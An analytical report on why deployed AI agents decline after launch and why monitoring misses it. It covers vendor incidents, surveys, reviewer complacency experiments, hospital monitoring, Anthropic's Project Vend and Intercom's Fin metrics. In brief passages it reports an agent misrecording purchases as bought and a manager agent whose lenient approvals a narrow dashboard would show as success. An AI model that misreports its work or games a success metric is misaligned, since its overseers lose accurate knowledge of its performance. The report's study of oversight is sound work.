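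Engineers who look for a cause after complaints begin will almost always find a change made shortly before them. Codex had more than 140 feature flags that OpenAI either removed or planned to remove, so there were many possible causes. An explanation deserves more trust if the company has tested it. Anthropic removed its instruction about length and measured the difference, and OpenAI measured accuracy after repeated compactions. Klarna can't rerun its 2024 customer service with more human staff to test whether customers would have been happier.

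Newspapers have little reason to report that a refund agent has worked normally for another month, so published cases can't show how often deployments fail. Coding agents are probably overrepresented, because their users are programmers who see hundreds of outputs, can tell when code is wrong and know how to write a useful bug report. A shopper who is wrongly denied a refund sees only one decision and has no earlier one to compare it with.

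### The mechanisms compared

The times in the table run from the introduction of a change, or from the point given, to its repair, reversal or explanation.

| Case | Likely mechanism | Time | Who noticed | Evidence of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: lower reasoning effort | Deliberate trade of quality for speed | 34 days | Users | Yes, slight in Anthropic's tests |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | Bug in sessions left idle | 15 days | Users | Yes, in those sessions |
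| Claude Code: length limits | New line in the system prompt | 4 days | Anthropic, after complaints | Yes, 3% on one test |
| Codex: complaints of autumn 2025 | Heavier use of compaction and tools, plus small faults | About 6 weeks from the model's launch | Users | None across versions |
| Codex: wrong settings | Silent failure after a security change | 100 days | An outside developer | Yes, on some computers |
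| Codex: "goblin" | Mistake in training | Several model versions | An outside engineer | No, discovered late |
| Klarna | Too much weight on cost and speed | About 15 months from the first claims | Customers and management | No |
| Commonwealth Bank | Savings overestimated after a short trial | About 2 months from launch | Staff and their union | No |

The clearest declines all followed a change the maker made to its own software. For a business that relied on Claude Code or Codex, these declines were a form of integration decay, because the product changed while the business's code and instructions stayed the same. The bug that deleted reasoning was also an edge case for Anthropic's testers. The Codex investigation offers some evidence of data drift, because people had changed how they used the agent. None of the accounts attributes a decline to concept drift.

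None of these accounts describes an agent that slowly got worse while the agent and everything it depended on stayed the same. This may be partly because a bug is easier to write a post-mortem about, since it has a date, a cause in the code and a fix. If an agent's score drops half a point a month because its customers' questions are changing, no single event prompts anyone to investigate, and the company may never have anything to publish.

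## What surveys and interviews say about deployed agents

Surveys and interviews can cover ordinary deployments that never make the news. But most of them collect answers only once, about agents that are still running or pilots that led nowhere, so they provide little evidence about agents getting worse over time.

### Agents that are still running

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, 14 of them in full production and six in the final stage of a pilot. They also collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents. Their main results use the 86 responses about systems in pilot or production.

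Most of these agents work under close control. In the survey, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. This keeps them out of the long runs in which experiments found steep losses. Six of the interviewed teams also gave their agents read-only access. With that access, the refund agent could recommend a refund but not pay it.

In the survey, 74% of respondents said they use human evaluation to check their agents. The paper's abstract says they "depend primarily" on it, but respondents could choose several methods, and many combined human review with automatic checks. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no benchmark (a set of test tasks with known answers) and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions in live use. Without a benchmark, a team would find it hard to tell whether its agent had got worse or its requests had become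 harder.

Human review can also hide a decline from customers, as long as the reviewer stays attentive. Suppose the refund agent makes 800 errors a month and a reviewer catches 90% of them, so 80 reach customers. If the agent's errors rise to 1,200 and the reviewer still catches 90%, only 40 more will reach customers, but the reviewer will have 360 more to correct.

Pan and colleagues call reliability the leading challenge, but the evidence is thin. In the survey, 11 of 29 respondents (38%) ranked "core technical performance" first among five kinds of challenge. That category includes reliability, but also speed, computing resources and the ability to serve more users. Data drift and concept drift belong to a different category, so the ranking can't show whether agents became less reliable over time. Leaders may also see different problems from the people who build agents. Anthropic, which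 sells models, surveyed over 500 technical leaders for *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*. Respondents named integration (46%), data quality (42%) and managing change among staff (39%) as challenges.

The interviews contain some evidence of why agents get worse. New models had broken some agents' workflows, so one team kept old models running beside the new ones. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports a survey in which 70% of respondents whose companies had replaced a model needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering. Pan and colleagues' interviews also suggest that very long prompts often grow gradually, as developers add exceptions and safeguards. This fits the account of prompt debt, but the researchers didn't measure whether agents with longer prompts performed worse.

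### Why the sample favours survivors

Pan and colleagues began with teams they knew at large technology companies, then recruited others through professional contacts and technical events about agents. They advertised the survey at similar events, in an online course and on social media. People with a working agent are probably more likely to attend such events and talk about their agent. Some companies also don't let their staff take part.

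The researchers also left retired systems out of their main results. Their interview guide included a question about agents that teams had abandoned before production, but all 20 agents in the case studies were still serving users. Suppose companies launched 100 agents a year ago, 40 got worse, and the companies switched off 30 of those. A survey of the remaining 70 would find that only 10 (14%) had declined, although 40% of the original 100 had.

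The samples behind individual results are small because every question was optional. Sixty people answered the question about steps, and 31 answered the one about evaluation. Even in a random sample of 31, a result of 74% would be compatible with a true share between about 57% and 86%. The findings are best read as Pan and colleagues present them, as qualitative evidence of how developers work rather than fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

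### Where the 95% figure comes from

Fortune (2025) reported in August that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, and many other outlets repeated the figure. It comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report by NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that develops infrastructure for AI agents. The report is based on interviews with representatives of 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. It gives these figures for how far organisations got with two kinds of tool.

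| | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose language models | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Embedded or task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95% is everyone outside the 5% who successfully implemented a task-specific tool. The report's summary describes these percentages as shares of organisations. If so, the 95% includes the 80% that never piloted such a tool, and a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. A company with nine failed pilots and one good one would also count as a success, because the figures would count organisations, not pilots. But the labelling is unclear. Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, complains that the chart doesn't show whether each percentage is a share of the whole sample or only of those who reached the previous stage.

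The meaning of "success" also changes within the report. Beside the chart, it means users or executives said a tool had caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, it means deployment beyond the pilot with measurable performance indicators. The summary gives the same 5% as the share that reached production, but also claims that 95% of organisations are getting "zero return". Raynovich quotes Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, who objects that a tool can bring some return without having a marked effect. Werbach asked the project to release its full data or retract the report.

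Another result is hard to reconcile with the chart. Challapally and colleagues write that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, and tools built internally about 33%. Any mixture of the two would have a deployment rate of at least 33%, above the quarter implied by the chart. A different definition of success could explain the gap, but a table in the report presents almost the same two numbers as shares of all deployments rather than as deployment rates.

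Wiblin (2026) argues that the 5% probably comes from the 52 interviews, which would make it two or three organisations. Even if the sample were random, three organisations out of 52 would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 1% to 16%. The sample was not random, and Challapally and colleagues warn that organisations willing to discuss their difficulties may be unusual. Wiblin also points out that all four authors work on the kind of agent technology the report recommends. He considers a 25% success rate impressive, but it rests on the same two or three organisations, so it is no more reliable than the 5%. Raynovich admits that his own evidence, a database of over 130 companies that report gains from AI, has the opposite bias because it collects successes.

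Even an accurate figure of this kind would not measure decline after deployment. Challapally and colleagues assessed returns six months after the pilot, which they acknowledge may be too soon for complex systems. If the refund agent handled 92% of requests correctly every month but the shop couldn't trace any extra profit to it, the agent could count as a failure even though it never got worse. An agent that brought in clear profits for six months and then began to make serious mistakes would count as a success.

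The report's interviews are more relevant to decline than its headline finding. One executive said of AI tools, "It's useful the first week, but then it just repeats the same mistakes." This describes a tool whose quality stays the same while its users lose patience. Another said that the company's process changed every quarter and that staff would go back to spreadsheets if the AI couldn't adapt. This is a concern about concept drift, but it doesn't show that any tool had failed for that reason. Challapally and colleagues recommend tools that remember and learn from feedback. In the experiments on agent memory, such learning sometimes helped and sometimes made agents worse.

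### Other headline figures

Two other popular statistics also concern projects that ended early. Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) cites the research company S&P Global as finding that 42% of generative AI pilots were abandoned. Pan and colleagues cite a June 2025 forecast by the research firm Gartner that companies will scrap over 40% of agent projects by 2027. The forecast is about cancellations and does not measure how many agents got worse.

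According to the headline of *AI Agent Statistics* (Sellers, 2026), 71% of respondents report that fewer than half of their department's agents reach long-term production. This figure is almost impossible to check, because the article is for paying subscribers and its public part doesn't name the survey, give the number of respondents or define "long-term". Even if the figure is accurate, the share of agents that last is very uncertain. If the other 29% of respondents said half or more, the average share per department could be anywhere from 15% to 64%.

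*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) gives more detail on the 2026 surveys by VentureBeat, a technology news site. Among respondents whose companies use autonomous agents, 75% said in July that their company let some changes go into production after automatic tests alone, without human review, or was preparing to allow this within a year. In August, the share fell to 56%. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them in this group. Only 32% of the group said their company already allowed such changes, and another 24% said it was preparing to.

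If both months' figures came from random samples of about 118 people, the 19-point drop would have a margin of error of about 12 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain it. But VentureBeat surveyed a different group of volunteers each month, and the groups may have differed in ways this margin doesn't cover. One known difference should have raised the figure, because the August sample had a larger share of people with the final say on AI purchases, who were more willing than others to do without human review. Machine Learning Times describes an earlier survey in the series in which two-thirds of respondents allowed or were preparing for unreviewed changes. The figure may therefore have risen before it fell, although the earlier percentage may include companies without autonomous agents. Few companies are likely to rewrite their software release rules every month, so these swings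 probably reflect differences between the samples, at least partly.

The question is also about trust in tests, not how agents perform over time. Another of Plumb's figures is more relevant to the gap between pilot and production. Among respondents whose companies test AI systems before release, 61% said that an agent or language-model feature had passed internal tests and then failed customers at least once in the previous twelve months. That is a share of respondents, not of agents. A company that releases 20 features, each with a 5% chance of such a failure, has a 64% chance of at least one. The figure also doesn't distinguish features that failed on their first day from those that worked for months before failing.

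### What machine-learning engineers said in 2022

Similar statistics circulated before companies began to use agents. In *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) mention anecdotal reports that 90% of machine-learning models never reach production. They interviewed 18 engineers who maintained models in production, for uses from banking to self-driving cars, and concluded that the figure was misguided. Engineers try many versions and release only the best, so most versions should never reach production. By the same reasoning, a company that runs ten cheap agent pilots and launches one may have spent its money well.

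The engineers expected their models to need regular maintenance. They retrained them on fresh data and went back to an older or simpler model when a new one performed badly. They kept several test sets up to date and added failures found in live use. Larger companies often released a change to 1% of users before extending it to more. Some engineers said improvements usually shrank in the later stages of a release, as regression to the mean would predict if they had picked the changes with the best early results.

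Teams that build agents can't copy all of this. Of the 20 teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, 14 used ready-made models without further training, so they would have to change their instructions or tools instead of retraining a model on last month's cases. They could maintain test sets, but most didn't have one. This comparison is only suggestive because both studies used small groups of volunteers.

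Interviews are better at finding kinds of problems than at showing how common each one is. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), a later paper on the research, reports that the main themes had emerged by the sixteenth interview and that later interviews confirmed them. This suggests the researchers had found the main themes among people like those they interviewed, but it doesn't show what share of models declined. Engineers may also rebuild a system before launch, so a company that compares its pilot with production may be comparing two different systems. *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), an interview study with 13 practitioners in Europe, examines the changes they make when they turn a machine-learning prototype into a product.

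### The missing year

None of these surveys follows the same agents from pilot through a year of use. Wharton Human-AI Research and GBK Collective's *Accountable Acceleration* (2025) comes closer than most, with surveys of business leaders in 2023, 2024 and 2025, but it tracks how organisations adopt generative AI rather than how well particular agents perform. VentureBeat repeats its surveys more often, but with different people each time.

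Pan and colleagues are working on direct audits of deployed systems, which could provide better evidence if they check the same agents repeatedly. The researchers would need to grade comparable samples of each agent's work from the pilot, from soon after launch and from several points in the following year. They would also need to keep agents that companies switch off in the results and record why. Otherwise the average quality would rise whenever a company gave up on a bad agent.

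## Why monitoring lapses and what it misses

A company could audit its agent by grading a sample of the agent's work every week. Such checks often fail because the right answers arrive late, the sample is too small, the test no longer resembles the work, or the reviewers stop looking closely.

### Answers that arrive late

In Kopanitsa's hospitals, staff knew within one to three days whether a patient had needed intensive care, but confirming sepsis took up to two weeks, and learning the outcome after a scan took up to a month. A company then needs more time to collect enough results to see a trend. Suppose the refund agent's errors rise from 800 to 1,200 a month on 1 January, and the shop relies on quarterly accounts that are ready in mid-April. The agent will have made about 1,400 extra errors before anyone sees the figures.

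Customers rarely complain about money they shouldn't have received, so complaints reveal fewer of the agent's wrong approvals than its wrong refusals. If the agent starts approving too many requests, complaints will fall, and a manager who relies on them will think the agent has improved. To detect the problem, staff have to grade a random sample of decisions that includes approvals as well as refusals.

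Telemetry is available the same day. The shop can use it to count orders that lack a parcel record, failed calls to the payment tool and requests the agent passes to staff. These figures can reveal a broken data feed long before the accounts do, but they don't show whether a decision was right. If the shop cuts its returns window from 30 days to 14 and the agent keeps using the old rule, every input will look normal and no tool will report an error.

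### What fifty cases a week can show

Suppose the shop's staff grade 50 random cases a week. If the agent's true success rate is 92%, the measured weekly rate has a standard error of √(0.92 × 0.08/50), or 3.8 percentage points. A fall to 88% is about one standard error. The staff would then find six errors a week on average instead of four, but they would find six or more in about one week in five even if the agent hadn't changed.

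If the shop investigated only in weeks when it found eight or more errors, an unchanged agent would trigger an investigation in 4.4% of weeks, or about twice a year. If the agent's accuracy had fallen to 88%, the shop would miss the decline in three out of four weeks.

Pooling several weeks helps. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the shop needs

n = [1.96 √(0.92 × 0.08) + 0.84 √(0.88 × 0.12)]² / 0.04² ≈ 405 cases.

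The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate, the 0.84 sets the chance of detection, and the 0.04 is the size of the fall. At 50 graded cases a week, detecting that four-point fall takes eight weeks. A ten-point fall takes only about 75 cases to detect, but a two-point fall takes about 1,500, or seven months of grading, so weekly samples of this size will catch a slow decline late.

The formula also treats the original 92% rate as exact, though the shop estimated it from only 300 pilot cases and it could be off by several points. Even if staff later graded every request, comparing the results with the pilot would miss a fall to 88% more than a quarter of the time. Grading several hundred more cases just after launch, when the agent is presumably still at its best, would give the shop a more reliable baseline.

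### False alarms

Drift detectors work without graded cases by comparing all recent inputs with those from an earlier period. Their usual problem is too many alarms. A team that runs 20 of these tests every day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, can expect 73 false alarms a year.

Even a real change in the inputs may be harmless. Kopanitsa found only a weak link between patient demographics and loss of calibration, and it was in the expected direction in six of twelve versions of the analysis. A hospital that set alerts for demographic changes would have investigated many that had little to do with its systems' accuracy.

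When harmful changes are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose a harmful change begins in 2% of weeks, and a detector goes off in 80% of those weeks and in 10% of the others. Over 100 weeks, it will average 1.6 correct alarms and 9.8 false ones, so only about one alarm in seven is real. Staff who have chased six false alarms will be slower to respond to the next alarm. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but also miss more real changes. An easier remedy is to grade an extra batch of cases after each alarm before anyone searches for a cause.

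### Tests and judges that go out of date

The 300 requests the shop saved from its pilot have a different weakness. The agent will keep scoring 92% on them even if the mix of live requests gets harder and its real success rate falls. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy Thoughtworks argue in *AI Assurance* that test sets need as much maintenance as the software itself. But adding new cases makes it hard to compare scores between quarters, so the shop would have to keep the old set and report results on the new cases separately.

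The grading can also change. Companies often use a second language model to grade the agent, and an update to that model can change the score even if the agent is the same.

Suppose the judge catches 80% of the agent's errors and wrongly rejects 5% of its correct answers. An agent that is right 92% of the time gets a pass rate of 0.92 × 95% + 0.08 × 20% = 89.0%. If a new version of the judge rejects 10% of correct answers, the pass rate falls to 84.4%, and the team will look for the cause of a decline that hasn't happened. If the new version rejects only 1% of correct answers and the agent's true rate has dropped to 88%, the pass rate will be 89.5%, which hides the decline.

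A judge's strictness can change even when the judge hasn't been updated. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgments in which language models checked compliance work. Long records of how the work was done made some judges confidently reject correct work, though they didn't make the judges miss more errors. An agent that starts writing longer accounts of its steps could therefore score worse with the same judge. To test for this, the shop can keep a set of old answers graded by people and have the judge grade them again whenever the judge, the agent or the form of the answers changes.

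### The complacency experiments

Many teams that run agents rely at least partly on people to check the output. Psychologists have studied this kind of work for decades, mostly focusing on pilots and flight simulators. They call it "complacency" when people monitor a system less often or less carefully than they should and miss failures as a result.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a classic experiment in which 24 adults performed three tasks at once on a simple flight simulator. They steered and managed the fuel by hand, while a computer monitored four gauges for faults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults, and the participants had to catch any the computer missed. For half the participants, the computer's reliability stayed constant, at either 87.5% (14 faults caught per block) or 56.25% (9 caught). For the others, it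 alternated between the two levels from one block to the next.

The groups did about equally well in the first block. By the fifth, people working with the changeable computer caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while those with the steady computer caught far fewer. The researchers then switched off the computer's fault detection for the last 20 minutes. The people who had worked with the steady computer improved but didn't catch up.

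Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported this complacency in 40 people after about 20 minutes with the automation. It disappeared when their only task was to watch the gauges. A supervisor who approves refunds between phone calls may therefore miss more errors than one who spends half an hour only approving refunds.

### Can a better agent be harder to check?

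People often cite these experiments to argue, plausibly, that a more reliable system's errors are harder to catch. A supervisor who reads 100 refund decisions a day will see about eight errors if the agent is 92% accurate, but only about one every two days if it is 99.5% accurate. She then gets less practice in recognising errors, and is less likely to find one in each minute of careful reading.

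The share of errors the supervisor catches would have to fall a lot to cancel out the benefit of a better agent. If the agent is 92% accurate and she catches 90% of its errors, 0.8% of all decisions are wrong and reach a customer. If accuracy rises to 98%, fewer wrong decisions will reach customers as long as she still catches more than 60% of the errors. If she caught only 50%, 1% of all decisions would be wrong and reach a customer, which is more than with the less accurate agent.

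The evidence on this point is mixed. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises several experiments in which complacency was more likely with highly reliable systems. In one, people caught more failures when the system was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the whole task by hand. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review, adds that operators tend to underestimate the chance of failure in systems that almost never fail.

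But in the 1992 experiment, people with the steady 87.5% computer did no worse than those with the steady 56.25% one, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. Performance depended on whether the computer's reliability changed. Both reliability levels are well below what a company would expect of an agent.

People don't always overtrust automation. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research in which people underestimated how reliable an imperfect aid was, and in which highly reliable aids made them faster and more accurate. In the experiment described in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants noticed some of an aid's bad advice on which way to steer. They followed its advice in 75.3% of trials when it was right and in 56.6% when it was wrong.

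### People who review AI output

More recent experiments have used AI systems of the kind that companies now deploy. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that caused a visible test failure in two, and had a fault that the supplied tests didn't detect in the other two. The researchers had told participants that passing the tests didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

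Participants found and fixed only 28 of 71 hidden faults (39%). For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others. Stronger programmers did better, but people who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had visibly failed, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the hidden fault. The second figure comes from only six people, so the contrast may be exaggerated. Seeing their own results may have helped more. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, they fixed 51% of hidden faults, up from 28%, though practice may explain some of the increase.

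None of this shows what happens over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It covers 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents submitted to public software projects between January and July 2025, and compares the earlier and later halves of the reviews by each of 400 regular reviewers. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell over those months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

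Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they didn't measure the code's quality. All the main agents received updates in 2025, which may have improved their code, and better code should get more approvals and fewer comments. The reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up study of the same reviewers, found no decline in four measures of how varied, specific and constructive their comments were, and the average comment stayed about the same length. Reviewers who were approving code without reading it would probably have written vaguer comments, so these results count against the simplest version of the habit explanation.

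Another experiment directly tested whether people notice a system getting worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 physicians worked with a diagnostic AI whose reliability declined over four blocks of cases. Afterwards, only six of them (12.5%) mentioned the decline without prompting. When the researchers asked whether anything about the system had changed, 37.5% said it had become less reliable. The physicians' average trust rating fell from 3.40 to 3.03, so some may have sensed a problem they couldn't name.

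Showing reviewers more information doesn't reliably help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers made them more accurate when the model was right, but didn't meaningfully help on the 76 questions it got wrong.

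Reviewers also take shortcuts. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers may treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. A supervisor could similarly trust the refund agent's polite explanation without opening the order.

### Whether hospitals check after launch

US hospitals provide the best figures on how many organisations check their models. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 national survey and found that about 65% of hospitals used predictive models built into their record systems, and 61% of those had tested the models' accuracy on their own data, according to MedTech Dive. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to run such tests, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias,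 study says* (2025).

The 2024 survey was the first in the series to ask about checks after launch. ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, reports that 79% of hospitals with predictive AI monitored or evaluated at least some of their models after launch. About 58% did so for all or most models and 20% for only some or a few. Another 18% of respondents didn't know, although the survey was meant for whoever knew most about the hospital's information technology.

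*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same survey with a slightly different group of hospitals. It found that 53.3% monitored most or all of their models after launch, while 32.6% didn't consistently do any of three things: test for accuracy, test for bias or monitor after launch.

Only about half of US hospitals answered the survey, and the researchers could adjust for hospital size and type but not for a hospital's interest in AI. A hospital that looks at a chart once a year could also have said that it monitors its models. The figures are also dated, because the 2024 monitoring questions were about predictive models and don't cover generative AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative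 AI in 2025, up from about 32% a year earlier.

Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. Most of the radiologists' AI projects weren't yet in full clinical use. They usually monitored the AI by manually reviewing old cases and comparing its results with the radiologist's report. They complained that nobody gave them time for this, and that colleagues didn't consistently record the AI's errors because doing so added to their work. Some vendors couldn't explain how to monitor their own products.

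### Who owns the checks, and when they are worth the cost

During a pilot, someone has a budget for grading and a decision that depends on the result. After launch, the pilot team moves to its next project, and grading becomes a cost with no visible benefit in most weeks. A manager who championed the agent also has little to gain from discovering that it has got worse. Nong and colleagues suggest similar reasons for weak evaluation in hospitals, including cost, a lack of technical staff, no financial incentive and a belief that it isn't required. They didn't measure how much each reason matters.

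In ONC's figures, 74% of hospitals named more than one body as accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and only 3% named none of those listed. Having several bodies can be a safeguard, like the separate layers of risk control in a bank, but each may assume that another is doing the work. Chow and colleagues found the same uncertainty over whether hospitals or vendors are responsible, with some radiologists seeing the duty as their own and others seeing it as shared.

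Some neglect may be sensible. Suppose it costs the shop £1 in staff time to check a refund decision and £5 to fix an error. The agent makes about 800 errors in 10,000 decisions a month, so checking every decision would cost £10,000 and save at most £4,000. Checking them all would be worth the money only if the average error cost more than £12.50. The 12 regular AI users Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed seemed to reason similarly. They described checking less when little was at stake, and saw real benefits in the time they saved.

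This is a good argument against reviewing every decision, but a weaker one against grading a sample. Grading fifty cases a week would cost the shop £2,600 a year, roughly what it would lose if a fall from 92% to 88% continued for six extra weeks. If such declines are rare or each error costs only pennies, even grading a sample may not be worthwhile.

The argument also depends on someone noticing the errors. If a customer complains about a wrongly refused refund, the shop can pay it a week later, but it can't correct a mistake it never hears about. Money paid to the wrong person may also be hard to recover. Chow and colleagues recommend checking more often when the risk to patients is higher. The shop could likewise review every refund above £200 and grade a small random sample of the rest.

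A company can't tell from accuracy alone how much review an agent needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. At the shop's volume, that would be a difference of 960 reviews a month.

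## Deployed systems that held steady or improved

Some agents have improved over a year or more of real use while their owners kept changing them. These cases show what kind of work went into the improvement, and sometimes how much, but not whether an agent would have held up without changes.

### A shop run by Claude

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius found suppliers, set prices and dealt with the customers, who were Anthropic staff. The shop lost money at first, and in June Anthropic wrote that "we would not hire Claudius". By December, Anthropic reported in *Project Vend* (2025) that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared, and Claudius was also running shops in New York and London.

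A lot had changed in between. Claudius had moved from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It had gained a customer database, a web browser for comparing prices and an inventory that showed what it had paid for each item. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. A second agent took over custom clothing and other merchandise, so Claudius could concentrate on food and drink. The staff who bought from Claudius were also getting tired of pressing for discounts. These changes happened over the same few months, and Anthropic doesn't separate their effects on profit.

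Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of Cash, but a dashboard that tracked only discounts would have made Cash look very successful.

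People still delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and stepped in when the agents made bad deals. The two agents were ready to agree to a fixed price for a large January delivery of onions until an employee told them that US law bans such contracts. Anthropic doesn't report how many hours of human help the shop needed, so readers can't compare the shop's profits with the cost of keeping it running.

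Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, later said that after six months the vending business was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring". He has an interest in saying so, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, also describes a test in which about 25 Fortune journalists sent another Andon Labs agent dozens of requests at once. The agent lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before the items were due. Petersson conceded that the agent does well with a single task and struggles with a hundred in parallel. A company that pilots such an agent during a quiet week could therefore see it get worse just because more people started using it.

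### Intercom's rising resolution rate

The software company Intercom publishes the average share of conversations that its customer-service agent, Fin, resolves. On the podcast Chain of Thought, Intercom's chief AI officer, Fergal Reid, said it was about 30% when Fin launched in 2023. Intercom's *Meet Fin 2* reports 51% at the launch of the second version, and its *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) reports 67% in March 2026. The company says the average, which covers more than 7,000 customers, has risen by about one percentage point every month.

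These are Intercom's own figures, and they depend on what "resolved" means. Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves after an answer without asking for more help (Sher, *Fin AI Agent outcomes*). A customer who gives up in frustration therefore counts as resolved, unless Fin detects the frustration and calls in a person. Intercom deducts the resolution if the customer later reopens the same conversation, but this misses anyone who emails or phones instead (*Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, a 2026 post on Intercom's forum).

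Reid says confirmed resolutions run at about 30% to 40% of the unconfirmed ones. Depending on how one reads that, the customer confirms the resolution in between 15 and 27 of every 67 resolved conversations. Intercom charges $0.99 per resolution, so how it detects them directly affects its revenue, as Intercom's *Was that helpful?* acknowledges. To avoid rewarding Fin for driving customers away, Reid's team checks that a change doesn't reduce confirmed resolutions.

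A generous definition of resolution inflates the reported rate more than it distorts the trend, as long as the definition stays the same. But in July 2026, Intercom changed the rate's denominator. *Update to Fin performance metrics* gives an example with 1,000 conversations, of which Fin took part in 750, had a chance to answer 500 and resolved 250. The old resolution rate was 250/750, or 33%, and the new one is 250/500, or 50%. Fin still resolves 25% of all conversations. The new rate may be a fairer measure of Fin's answers, but anyone who compared an old report with a new one would see a large improvement even if Fin performed the same.

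The rise to 67% came before that change and is large enough that it is probably real. But the figure is an average over a changing group of companies. Those whose agents did badly may have stopped using Fin, so the average can't show how many individual deployments got worse.

### Better models, repairs and easier work

An agent's success rate can rise because its owner installs a better model, fixes known faults or gives it easier work. Reid attributes the vast majority of Fin's gain to the parts around the main language model. These include a step that rewrites each customer's question in a standard form, a search for relevant help articles and a model that ranks the results. Intercom trained the search on records of which articles had resolved real questions.

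Reid also thinks general models are becoming about as good as Fin's main task requires. Some second-hand company figures fit this view. According to awesome-ai-radar's *Intercom Fin Apex 1.0*, Fin resolved 71.1% of conversations when running on either GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.5, and 73.1% when running on a model Intercom trained itself.

A customer's own repairs can raise the resolution rate more than improvements to the agent do. At the education company Pupil Progress, Fin's rate had been stuck at about 55%, according to Support Stack's *From 55% to 75% Fin Resolution in 2 Months with Tobi Davis*. The company then rewrote its help centre and put Fin at the front of its support service. Conor (2025), in *How Pupil Progress went from 55% to 75% Fin Resolution Rate*, reports that the rate reached about 75% within two months and has since stayed between 75% and 80% each week. The average for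 all customers was rising by a point a month, so improvements to Fin itself would explain only about two of the 20 points. Some of the rest may come from easier work, because an agent that answers first also gets the simple questions that staff used to handle.

The refund agent's score could rise in the same way without the agent handling any request better. If the shop sent everything except plain returns to staff, the agent's success rate would rise from 92% to the 96% it achieved on plain returns in the pilot, but the share of all requests it handled correctly would fall from 92% to 80%. That may be a sensible decision, and the shop can avoid misreading the higher success rate by reporting both figures.

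Better models can also hide decay in the rest of a system. Suppose outdated documents and small tool faults lower the refund agent's accuracy by half a point a month, and a new model adds three points every six months. Accuracy falls from 92% to 89%, returns to 92% and falls again. A manager who checks accuracy only after each upgrade sees a steady 92%, although the document and tool problems have reduced it by a total of six points over a year. If the next model does not improve accuracy, perhaps because the remaining errors come from missing information, the decline will seem to have started that month.

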